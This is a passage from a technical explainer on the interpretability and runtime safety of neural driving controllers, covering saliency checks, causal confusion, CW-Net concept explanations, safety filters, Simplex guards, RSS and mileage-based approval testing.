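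The method's second weakness is that its four steps use only the convolutional layers, even though PilotNet's last three layers turn features into a steering command. If those three layers were filled with random weights, the car would steer at random, but the saliency map would not change.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting from the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, stayed much the same even though the network no longer worked. Those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead.

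Newer methods still have this problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of University of Cambridge lecture slides, warns that methods applied to a trained network may fail to explain it, so the explanation can be wrong as well as the network. The slides also note that these methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model.

### Masking regions to see what changes

Kim and Canny use attention weights to explain their network's steering. The network divides the image into a grid of 200 places and computes a weight for each, with all the weights adding up to one. It multiplies the features at each place by the weight before it computes the steering, so a place with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. But a high weight doesn't prove that a place influenced the steering, because the attention stage has to pass on everything that might matter. For example,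 it gives weight to bushes, where road signs often stand, but a later stage may not use them.

To find which parts of the image influence the network's predictions, Kim and Canny scatter 500 random points over it, denser where attention is higher, and group them into clusters. They then black out the area around each cluster and run the network again, keeping the cluster on the map shown to the user only if the predictions get worse. By this test, 62% and 58% of the clusters were spurious on two of their driving datasets. An unfiltered attention map would have presented these clusters as reasons for the network's decisions. Training the network with attention did not reduce its accuracy.

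Masking one region at a time can also discard real causes. Suppose a network holds its lane as long as it has either the left or the right lane marking. Blacking out either one alone changes nothing, so the filter would drop both, although the network needs at least one of them. Shapley values handle this case better because each marking is added before the other in some of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

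Another problem is how the filter measures influence. It keeps a region only if blacking it out lowers prediction accuracy. If a patch of glare makes the network steer wrongly, blacking it out would raise accuracy. Taken literally, the rule therefore deletes the patch an engineer most needs to find. Measuring how much the command changes, in either direction, would keep it.

Even a correct heat map leaves much unexplained. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) notes that such a map may not satisfy someone developing a steering network, because it shows where the network's evidence lies but not how the network turns that evidence into an angle. Missing highlights are also hard to interpret. In *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), maps for another driving network sometimes omitted important cues, such as those a driver looks both ways for before turning right. Either the network ignored these cues,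 which would be a dangerous fault, or it used them and the map failed to show it.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A region of the camera image can influence the network's command even when the network should not rely on it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. It then scores well on held-out recordings but never starts to brake on the road, because the light comes on only after braking begins. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to use the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

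The previous command can cause the same confusion as a dashboard light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose a driver presses the brake twice and releases it twice in a minute, and the recording has ten frames a second. A controller that repeats the previous command is right on 596 of the 600 frames, an accuracy above 99%. But when it drives the car itself, if it starts without braking, it never brakes.

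De Haan and colleagues take their driving evidence from an earlier experiment in the video game *GTA V*. The experiment compared two networks that were identical except that one also received the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

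The network with more information predicted the human driver better but drove worse. The collision counts varied so much between runs that they would be weak evidence alone, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler tasks where they controlled the cause. In Pong, they printed the previous action in a corner of the screen. The network trained on these images had a lower error on held-out recordings than the one trained on ordinary images, but it scored fewer points when it played the game.

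Their remedy is to train one network that can work from any subset of its inputs. During training, a random mask of zeros and ones switches inputs off, and the network also receives the mask. They then let the network control the system under different masks and fit a linear model that predicts the total reward from the mask, to show which inputs help and which harm. Alternatively, they ask a human expert what to do in the states where the masked versions disagree most. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose the mask without using rewards or querying an expert, by varying the state in which the system starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that actually influenced the expert being imitated.

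Causal confusion is the best argument for explaining networks, because it doesn't show up in ordinary test scores. If a network relied on the dashboard, a faithful saliency map would highlight it, and an engineer could cover the dashboard the same day. But whether a map is faithful can depend on a technical choice that users seldom notice.

Consider a confused network that brakes exactly when the light is on. In its recordings, a pedestrian and the light appear together in 10% of frames, and neither appears in the rest. To compute Shapley values for a frame with both, a tool needs the command for "pedestrian present, light unknown". It may fill in the light from recorded frames that contain a pedestrian, where the light is always on. Then the pedestrian gets

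½(1 − 0.1) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45

and the light also gets 0.45. Half the credit goes to a pedestrian whom the network ignores. If the tool instead fills in the light from all frames, whether or not they contain a pedestrian, the pedestrian gets zero and the light gets 0.9, which is right. This version has to run the network on combinations that are missing from the recordings, such as a pedestrian with the light off. The car will meet that combination the first time it drives alone.

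### Reasons in words

Some driving models now generate written explanations of their decisions, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, which outputs a reasoning trace alongside its trajectory. A passenger would need training to understand a heat map, but not a sentence like "slowing for a pedestrian at the kerb". Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, objects that natural-language explanations are understandable but may not be accurate. He works at the robotaxi company Motional and co-developed a competing method, but his objection is still a serious one.

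How much weight a written explanation of a driving decision deserves depends on how the text is connected to the trajectory. Text that a separate language model generates after the drive cannot have influenced the trajectory. If one network produces text and trajectory in parallel from the same internal features, the two may always agree without either affecting the other, as two thermometers in the same room do. Text that the model generates first and then feeds into its trajectory stage can influence the trajectory, but that stage usually receives the camera features as well and may make little use of the text.

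An engineer can test whether the sentence affects the trajectory by changing the text and keeping the images. For example, the engineer can replace "a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, so brake" with "the road is clear, so keep going" and compute the trajectory again. If the car would still brake at the same point, the sentence did not cause the braking. A rewording with the same meaning should not change the trajectory. If it does, the trajectory stage is reacting to something other than the sentence's meaning.

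A model can pass this test, changing its trajectory when the text is edited, and still state a false reason. Suppose people wrote the training explanations and named the pedestrian as the reason for braking. The dashboard light predicts their sentence as well as it predicts the braking, so a confused model could write "pedestrian" because the light is on, then brake because it wrote "pedestrian". Detecting this takes a second experiment that removes the pedestrian from the scene, leaves the light on, and checks whether the sentence changes.

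Making the text decisive also has a price. Once the trajectory really follows from the sentence, a mistaken sentence becomes a mistaken manoeuvre.

### A planner that must decide through concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, applies the same idea with a fixed list of concepts instead of free text. It is the system from MIT and Motional whose car braked for a phantom vehicle beside a traffic cone. Kenny and colleagues first described it in a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

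CW-Net explains a planner that takes a list of detected objects, the map and the route, and outputs a trajectory. A separate controller turns that trajectory into steering and throttle commands, so the explanation would not cover a late or oscillating steering command. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* places a concept layer directly before the control commands, which is closer to what explaining a learned controller would require.

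The original planner works in four parts. A scene encoder H turns the scene s into a list of numbers h. A generator G proposes k candidate trajectories τ₁ to τₖ. A second encoder E combines the scene with each candidate, and a final reward layer R scores how closely the candidate resembles human driving:

zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ), rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

The car follows the candidate with the highest score. Motional trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving. CW-Net removes R and puts two new layers in its place:

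cᵢ = C(zᵢ), r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

C is a concept classifier with one output unit per concept, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". R′ computes the new score from these units alone.

The team froze the weights of H, G and E and trained only C and R′. C learned to reproduce labels for types of driving scenario, and R′ learned to pick the trajectory that the original planner would have picked. The training set held 130 million labelled examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Freezing avoids retraining a planner that already works, but C can detect only what the frozen encoders already represent.

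In closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners, CW-Net's driving scores differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every metric, compared with a 40% loss in the early design with named quantities. These scores are averages, so the two planners can still choose differently in a particular scene. CW-Net is in effect a surrogate for the planner's last layer, and the explanation applies to the surrogate, which is not a problem as long as the surrogate drives the car.

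The concepts were less accurate than the driving. In the preprint, averaged across concepts, the classifier found 77% of the cases that carried a given label (recall), but when it reported a concept, the label agreed only 23% of the time (precision). For "Close to cyclist", the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.00. The *Nature* version also reports classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

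### Stops on the test track

The tests on a real car took place on closed ground with an experienced safety driver. A screen showed the planned trajectory and a percentage for each concept.

In one test, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the screen showed a high value for "Close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. After the driver manually moved the car away from them and re-engaged the system, the value fell and the car drove on. This is evidence that the car was stopping because of the parked cars rather than the zone. However, the test used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept units run alongside the decision and do not feed into it, so the reading happened to be a correct clue but did not cause the stops.

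The main version of CW-Net was running at the traffic cone, and removing the cone was a cleaner experiment because it changed only one thing. The car's speed and concept curves barely changed. By the team's measure of how much two curves differ, the runs with and without the cone were 1.12 and 1.6 apart, compared with more than 200 for random pairs of events. This rules out the cone as the cause. An engineer could test whether the concept was the cause by holding the "Approaching stopped vehicle" unit at zero and checking whether the planner then picks a trajectory that keeps going.

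In the cyclist test, a near-zero reading rightly made the driver more cautious. The car's perception system had detected the rider, but The Rundown reports that the experimental planner was not configured to take cyclists as input.

The explanation exposed this fault but prevented nothing, since the rule-based backup would have stopped the car even with the screen switched off. The reading alone could not have identified the fault, because a unit that practically never detects cyclists also stays low when the planner handles a cyclist well through its other units. Only the later analysis of the planned trajectories confirmed the fault, but the reading prompted someone to investigate. Without the reading, a series of successful stops would have counted as evidence that the planner was safe around cyclists.

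The team dropped a fourth braking event from the study because the trajectory generator had caused it. CW-Net explains a choice among candidate trajectories. If the generator proposes only trajectories that brake, the car brakes whatever the concepts are.

### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful, and Kenny told MIT News that this "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". In the main architecture, part of this claim is true by construction. R′ takes only the concept units as input, so the scene can influence the choice among candidates only through them. Saliency maps and written commentary offer no such guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only the route that information takes, which is weaker than proving the explanation correct.

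The claim does not extend to the labels. Kenny and colleagues describe the phantom vehicle at the cone as a faithful report of a mistaken detection. They may be right, but with an average precision of 23%, the "Approaching stopped vehicle" unit could equally be responding to something that often accompanies stopped vehicles, such as a narrowing road, and the percentage would look the same. They acknowledge that CW-Net can't show why it matched a scene to a concept.

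A less obvious gap concerns which concept decided. The planner computes a separate set of concept values for every candidate trajectory, and the screen shows only those of the winner. Suppose R′ is a weighted sum with weight 2 for "Approaching stopped vehicle" and weight 1 for "Close to another vehicle", and there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
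|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Keep going | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.95 |

The car brakes, and the screen shows 90% for the stopped vehicle and 20% for the nearby one. The stopped vehicle added 1.8 to the scores for both braking and the runner-up action, so it had no effect on the choice. The nearby vehicle decided the choice by adding 0.05 more to the score for braking. A better display would show how much more each concept added to the winning action's score than to the runner-up's, which here is 0 for the stopped vehicle and 0.05 for the nearby one.

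This could matter a lot in practice, because the labels describe types of scene and all the candidates at a given moment share one scene. If C gave every candidate the label of its scene, R′ would score them all the same, leaving no basis for choosing between them. The choice must therefore depend on differences between candidates that a scene label does not describe. Some labels may partly describe the car's own motion, which would reduce the problem, but the percentages on the screen are still a poor guide to the choice.

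### Whether people predict better

The preprint also reports an online study of the effect on people other than the safety driver. The 120 participants followed the three test-track situations and rated how far they agreed with the driver's initial, wrong belief. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the other received a generic one of similar length and difficulty. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

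That is a large effect, but the study can't show whether the explanations were faithful or merely plausible. In each situation the driver was wrong and the explanation contradicted the driver, so anyone who believed the explanation would score well. An invented explanation that contradicted the driver might have had the same effect. A harder test would include cases where the driver is right and the explanation on the screen is wrong.

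The studies in *Nature* come closer to what supervisors need, because participants had to predict what the car would do. The Rundown reports one study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Predictions improved, including for surprising events. The second study's public-road recordings came from a human-driven car, and neither study measured whether explanations prevent crashes.

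Trust is a poor proxy for the quality of an explanation. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) found that well-designed explanations raised drivers' awareness of the situation and their trust in the car, and that the explanations that produced the most trust also demanded more mental effort. In the cyclist test, however, the explanation was useful because it lowered trust, and one that reassured the driver would have been harmful.

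The mental effort of interpreting an explanation matters more at higher speeds. According to The Rundown, the CW-Net team describes the system on its project page as a proof of concept and reports that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 28 metres during a two-second look at a screen. False alarms would add to the problem, because a driver who finds most reported concepts wrong will soon stop checking them.

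The case for explanation is therefore much stronger for engineers than for drivers. An engineer can treat every map, sentence or concept as a guess and test it by moving the cone, masking the region or editing the text, which saves work even if only half the guesses are right. A driver has to act on an explanation before anyone can check it. Until someone measures how often such displays mislead, a driver has good reason to slow down when an explanation is worrying, but not to relax when it is reassuring.

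## Guarding an unverified controller while it drives

A driver can act on a worrying explanation only if there is time to read it. Some engineers therefore add a runtime guard, a much simpler component that checks each of the network's commands and overrides the unsafe ones. They verify the guard instead of explaining or verifying the network. The guard may consist of a few inequalities and a braking routine, even when the network has billions of weights.

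This approach suits camera-fed networks because they are too large to prove safe and no readable controller can yet replace them. NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end driving models with Halos, a safety system announced in March 2025 that includes an "algorithmic safety layer". Waymo's onboard validation layer has a similar role.

### Switching to a fallback in time

The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, has an advanced controller (here the network), a simple, verified fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Engineers first used it to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

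The module has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the car within its safety limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which violate no safety limit, from recoverable states, where the fallback can keep the car in admissible states indefinitely.

For a fallback that brakes as hard as it can, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the recoverable states by the braking distance v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. A car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs

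20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

to stop. If the controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds, the car covers another 2 metres before the next chance to intervene. The module can therefore let the network hold its speed only while the obstacle is at least 35.3 metres away. At 35 metres the fallback takes over, and the car stops 1.7 metres short.

If the network might instead accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the limit rises to 36.4 metres. A module that checks each command can wait until 35.3 metres to switch when the command is to hold speed. One that checks only the car's state must allow for the worst command and switch at 36.4 metres.

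Control also has to return to the network at some point, and if the module uses the same limit for switching in both directions, the car may alternate between braking and accelerating. A larger margin for switching back prevents this. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) reduces the jolt of switching by blending the two controllers' commands with changing weights, but a proof about the fallback doesn't automatically cover the blended commands.

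Another option is to stack several fallbacks. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) puts two behind the advanced controller. The first still pursues a driving goal, while the second only avoids collisions. Each has its own switching condition, which triggers early enough for that fallback to work.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A barrier-function filter corrects the network's command instead of replacing it. In every control period it solves

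minimise ‖u − u_net‖² over all commands u the car can carry out

subject to h(g(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

where u_net is the network's command, g(x, u) is the state one period later and the second line is the barrier condition from the proofs above. If the network's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

For the braking car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, d − v²/12. With γ = 1, the car may use up its whole margin in one period, so the filter first acts at 35.3 metres, as the Simplex module does. At 34.5 metres, it changes "hold speed" to braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, where Simplex would brake at 6. But this leaves no margin, and a tenth of a second later the filter must also brake fully. With γ = 0.1, it first acts at 53.3 metres and requires the same 2.5 metres per second squared at 45 metres, so the car brakes earlier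 and more gently.

The smallest change now can therefore mean a larger one later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of how much the filter will have to intervene in the future, so that it can correct a command that the barrier condition still permits. The filter always enforces that condition, so a poor estimate can make the ride rougher but cannot make the filter accept a command that violates it.

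A badly chosen h causes a more serious failure. Suppose h is the distance to the obstacle and γ is 0.5. At 20 metres per second, the filter lets the car hold its speed until the obstacle is 4 metres away. One period later the car is 2 metres away and may cover only one metre in the next period, so it would have to halve its speed in a tenth of a second. No command can slow the car that quickly, so the filter's problem has no solution.

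Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, measured how often this leads to crashes. They tested driving networks from early in training, whose vehicles still collided often, behind various filters in a simulated roundabout and intersection with 12 to 16 vehicles. Their own filter predicts how each vehicle would brake to a standstill along its route and uses the smallest clearance on the way as h. As long as h is not negative, the vehicles can still stop safely.

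| Guard | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed | Switches to full fallback per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Five filters that look one step ahead | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Filter with a fixed look-ahead | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Full fallback whenever a command fails the check | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

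Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the filter's problem had no solution. Vehicles still crashed when one of these filters used the exact shapes of the cars and road, so the short look-ahead caused the collisions. The fourth guard was as safe as the last, but it put each vehicle into its fallback about every 1.5 seconds on average, compared with every 30 seconds for the last.

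The guarantee assumes that all vehicles cooperate and share their positions and routes without delay. It also applies only at the control instants, which are 0.1 seconds apart. At the simulation's speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, a car moves 1.4 metres between those instants, more than the 10-centimetre clearance required between vehicles.

### Checking a manoeuvre against all lawful traffic

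A car cannot know which routes human drivers will take, so online reachability analysis computes where they could go. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried this in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, extended it to arbitrary urban traffic and defined the goal as legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

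Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the check step by step:

1. Any planner, learned or not, proposes a trajectory.
2. The guard computes every place that each other road user could lawfully occupy over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last moment on the trajectory at which the car can still brake or swerve clear of all those places.
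4. From that moment it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the car may follow the proposal up to that moment. Otherwise it continues on the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe ending.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and from then on it always has a verified plan to fall back on.

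The pair tested this on a BMW 7 Series with a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car without reacting to it. After seven seconds the guard took over and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. In another test, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the guard steered the BMW onto the shoulder. The checks took between 13 and 26 milliseconds, and the BMW hit nothing in 127 drives.

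### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Computing every lawful movement takes a lot of modelling. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which replaces much of that modelling with formulas for safe distances. RSS formalises five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The guarantee is that the car won't cause an accident, but it can still be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it.

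For a car following another at speeds v_r (rear) and v_f (front), the safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a the strongest acceleration of the rear car during that time, b the braking it will then manage at least, and B the hardest braking it expects from the front car. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at b or harder once ρ has passed, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

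With both cars at 20 metres per second, ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 22 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 27 metres, and a rear car following at 22 may hit it. If no limit is assumed on the front car's braking, the gap must be 47 metres to allow for it stopping instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such caution would obstruct traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

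These rules apply to any planner, so they can guard a network. For each nearby car, the rules give a limit on the controlled car's acceleration, and the guard applies the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in KeYmaera X that the rules for driving along a lane prevent collisions in the model.

RSS relies on other drivers following common-sense rules, as Pek and Althoff object, but their own guarantee excludes anyone who breaks traffic law. Both methods state their assumptions, so a regulator can dispute the assumed braking limit of 8 m/s² or the list of lawful manoeuvres without knowing anything about the network.

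### A checker that is itself learned

More detailed equations for the car make reachability analysis slower. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) used a bicycle model with tyre forces, which took the conventional tool NNV about 10 seconds per step. They trained a network, called a neural operator, on a million of NNV's results to predict the next reachable set from the current one. It takes 0.1 seconds per step. In two sets of 100 random driving situations, its "safe" or "unsafe" classifications always matched NNV's.

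However, the operator's sets are not over-approximations. For a single car, they covered an average of 98.6% of the area of possible positions that NNV computed after one step, and 95.1% after five steps. A car that the operator had declared safe could hit an obstacle in the missing 5%. A hundred matching verdicts are also consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the operator may sometimes misjudge safety.

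If a learned checker's approval alone lets a command through, the original problem returns, because one unverified network is guarding another. The problem is smaller, though, because the checker's task is narrow and a verifier might be able to bound its error. Engineers could then enlarge each predicted set by that bound. An average coverage of 95% can't replace the bound.

A guard can also save time without losing soundness. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a coarse model that overestimates what other traffic can do and refine it while time remains. If time runs out, the guard may brake unnecessarily, but it won't approve an unsafe plan. Xu and colleagues compute a command with a fast approximate solver, test it against the exact inequality, and fall back to braking if it fails. A neural network could replace the solver without weakening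 the guarantee.

Learned guards are most appealing where nobody can write down the safe set. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) learns a barrier function for controllers that work from camera images. Other learned guards have run on real vehicles. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned filter corrected a human driver's steering and torque on an oval track and kept the car within the track's edges, taking about 3 milliseconds per step. These are good test results, but they are the same kind of evidence that already exists for the driving network.

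### What an override explains

The braking filter acts at 34.5 metres because holding speed would leave 32.5 metres and stopping takes 33.3. It can record this reason along with its change to the command, from zero to 2.5 metres per second squared of braking. The explanation is faithful because the comparison of those two distances caused the change. If several constraints apply at once, such as a car ahead and a lane edge, an engineer can find which one forced the correction by dropping them one at a time and solving the problem again.

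The log doesn't show why the network commanded a constant speed. The network may have missed the obstacle, misjudged the distance or learned that the guard would brake anyway, and each fault needs a different repair. But engineers can use the overrides to choose which moments to examine with saliency maps or masking, which can't identify those moments themselves. Engineers should read the log even when every drive ends safely, because in the cyclist test the car stopped without incident only after a backup overrode a dangerous plan.

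### How often guards intervene

Pek and Althoff also ran their guard on recordings of a human driver in afternoon traffic near Munich, treating the driver's inputs as the proposed motion. In the one drive of four with the most interventions, the guard would have stepped in at 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%). On manual review, 47 interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 (0.87% of all checks) were false alarms, most because the guard did not account for right-of-way rules at junctions and some because its solver failed.

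The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers wouldn't immediately notice. At the route's average speed, though, this means braking at about 2 metres per second squared for no visible reason, and a driver close behind would have to react. The rates are also for a human driver, so a network could trigger the guard far more or less often.

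A guard with optimistic assumptions rarely intervenes, so fewer interventions are not always better. Suppose the road is wet and a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 6, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the guard still assumes 6, it starts braking 33.3 metres from an obstacle, and the car hits it at 11.5 metres per second, or about 42 kilometres per hour. Up to that point, the guard's calculations would have indicated no problem.

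Always assuming 4 would avoid this crash, but it would raise the RSS gap in the example from 22 to 40 metres, and other drivers would keep pulling into the space. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) instead adds a verified monitor that estimates how far the car's behaviour departs from its model, and updates the fallback's model when conditions change. A 0.3-second brake delay also adds 6 metres at this speed. If perception misses the obstacle, the guard won't brake for it, however these numbers are set.

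### Networks that lean on the guard

A network trained behind a guard may never learn to avoid danger itself. If its reward depends on speed and the guard prevents every crash, the network can drive at full speed towards each obstacle and rely on the guard to brake. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns of this dependence but does not treat it as a problem as long as the same guard stays on after training.

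*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network can learn behind a safety filter without regard to safety and, given enough training, perform as well as one trained to meet the safety constraints. This counters the objection that guards limit performance. The proof assumes that the filter works, so it doesn't show how the network would behave if the filter failed.

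Training can reduce the network's dependence on the filter. Xu and colleagues penalize the network in proportion to how much the filter changes its command, so it learns to produce commands that need less correction. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) uses the barrier condition as a reward, then measures the correction a filter would have made, without applying it. By this measure, the best network would have needed an average correction of 1.3%, compared with 10.0% and 1.9% for networks trained with two common safety rewards.

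Such networks still need the guard. Xu and colleagues trained networks with a reward based on their longer look-ahead. Without any filter, these networks had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on their training map, compared with 0.86 for networks trained with a common reward based on time to collision. The rate for the look-ahead reward rose to 0.59 on an unfamiliar map. A low accident rate with the guard on is weak evidence that the network drives well by itself, so engineers should also test the network in simulation with the guard off, especially if the network and the guard rely on the same cameras and can miss the same lorry.

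## Judging the car by tests: standards and regulators

An approval authority may receive a small network with a proof, a decision tree, or a camera-fed network with billions of weights and a guard around it. Many regulators and carmakers prefer not to have a separate rule for each, so they judge how the whole vehicle behaves without inspecting the controller. In slides for the FIA, the international motoring federation, Krid (2021) calls this the black-box approach and describes it as critical for safety, supported by road tests, simulation and audits.

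Such tests measure crashes, which are what people want to prevent, on a car with real tyres, cameras and steering delay. A proof has to make assumptions about all of these. The same tests work for any design, so the rules don't have to change when a maker replaces separate modules with one network. In the cyclist tests described earlier, a whole-vehicle test would have rightly passed the car, because its backup did stop it. It would not have revealed that the planner was about to hit the rider, which matters once somebody changes the backup.

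The main difficulty is how much testing it takes.

### How many miles are enough

In 2016 the research organisation RAND worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show by mileage alone that it is as safe as human drivers. The US average it used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate λ per mile, and each kills one person, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives

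n = ln 20 / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet with a rate of 1.09 or more deaths per 100 million miles would have at most a one in twenty chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. If a fleet does drive that far without one, its maker can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse than the average of 1.09. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

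The test also often fails good cars. A fleet as safe as the average passes only 5% of the time, and one twice as safe passes 22%. Each death during the test increases the distance the fleet must drive.

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Miles |
|---|---|
| Rate no worse than 1.09, with no deaths | 275 million |
| The same, with one death | 435 million |
| The same, with two deaths | 578 million |
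| Rate better than 1.09, when it is really 20% better | about 5 billion |

In the last case, about 43 people would die before there was enough data to confirm the improvement. Even if none of Waymo's 170 million driverless miles through 2025 had involved a death, they would support only a claim of at most 1.76 deaths per 100 million miles.

A road test needs fewer miles if it counts events more common than deaths. For a type of crash a hundred times as common as a death, 2.75 million miles are enough. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths. Suppose a car brakes early for everything it detects but never detects a person lying in the road. It would have few minor collisions but could still kill someone.

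Europe's suggested safety target is stricter than the US average. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. At an average speed of 50 kilometres per hour, the US average death rate is about three times that. Demonstrating that a vehicle meets the European criterion by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about four and a half years for 1,500 vehicles driving twelve hours a day. No manufacturer can do that before launch, but the footnote allows other metrics and methods.

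### Scenarios and operating conditions

Most miles are uneventful, so testers learn more from the situations in which cars crash. They begin with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the maker designed the system, such as an area, a type of road, the weather and the time of day. The maker of a shuttle restricted to one business park in dry daylight doesn't have to show that it can handle snow, but the shuttle must detect when it is about to leave its ODD and stop safely, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

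Within the ODD, the European Commission's regulation distinguishes nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical scenarios (rare or difficult conditions that call for an emergency response) and failure scenarios, in which a component breaks. Some come with exact limits. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

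where v is the closing speed, β the braking deceleration (6 metres per second squared), ρ the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). Suppose a van doing 20 kilometres per hour cuts in front of an automated car doing 50. The closing speed is 8.3 metres per second and the threshold 0.94 seconds, which is a gap of 7.9 metres. If the gap is larger, the car must not hit the van, provided the van was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If it is smaller, the regulation accepts that a collision may happen. For a shuttle with standing passengers, whom hard braking would throw to the floor, β is only 2.4 and the gap grows to 15.8 metres.

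Other limits cover pedestrians and cyclists. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 kilometres per hour.

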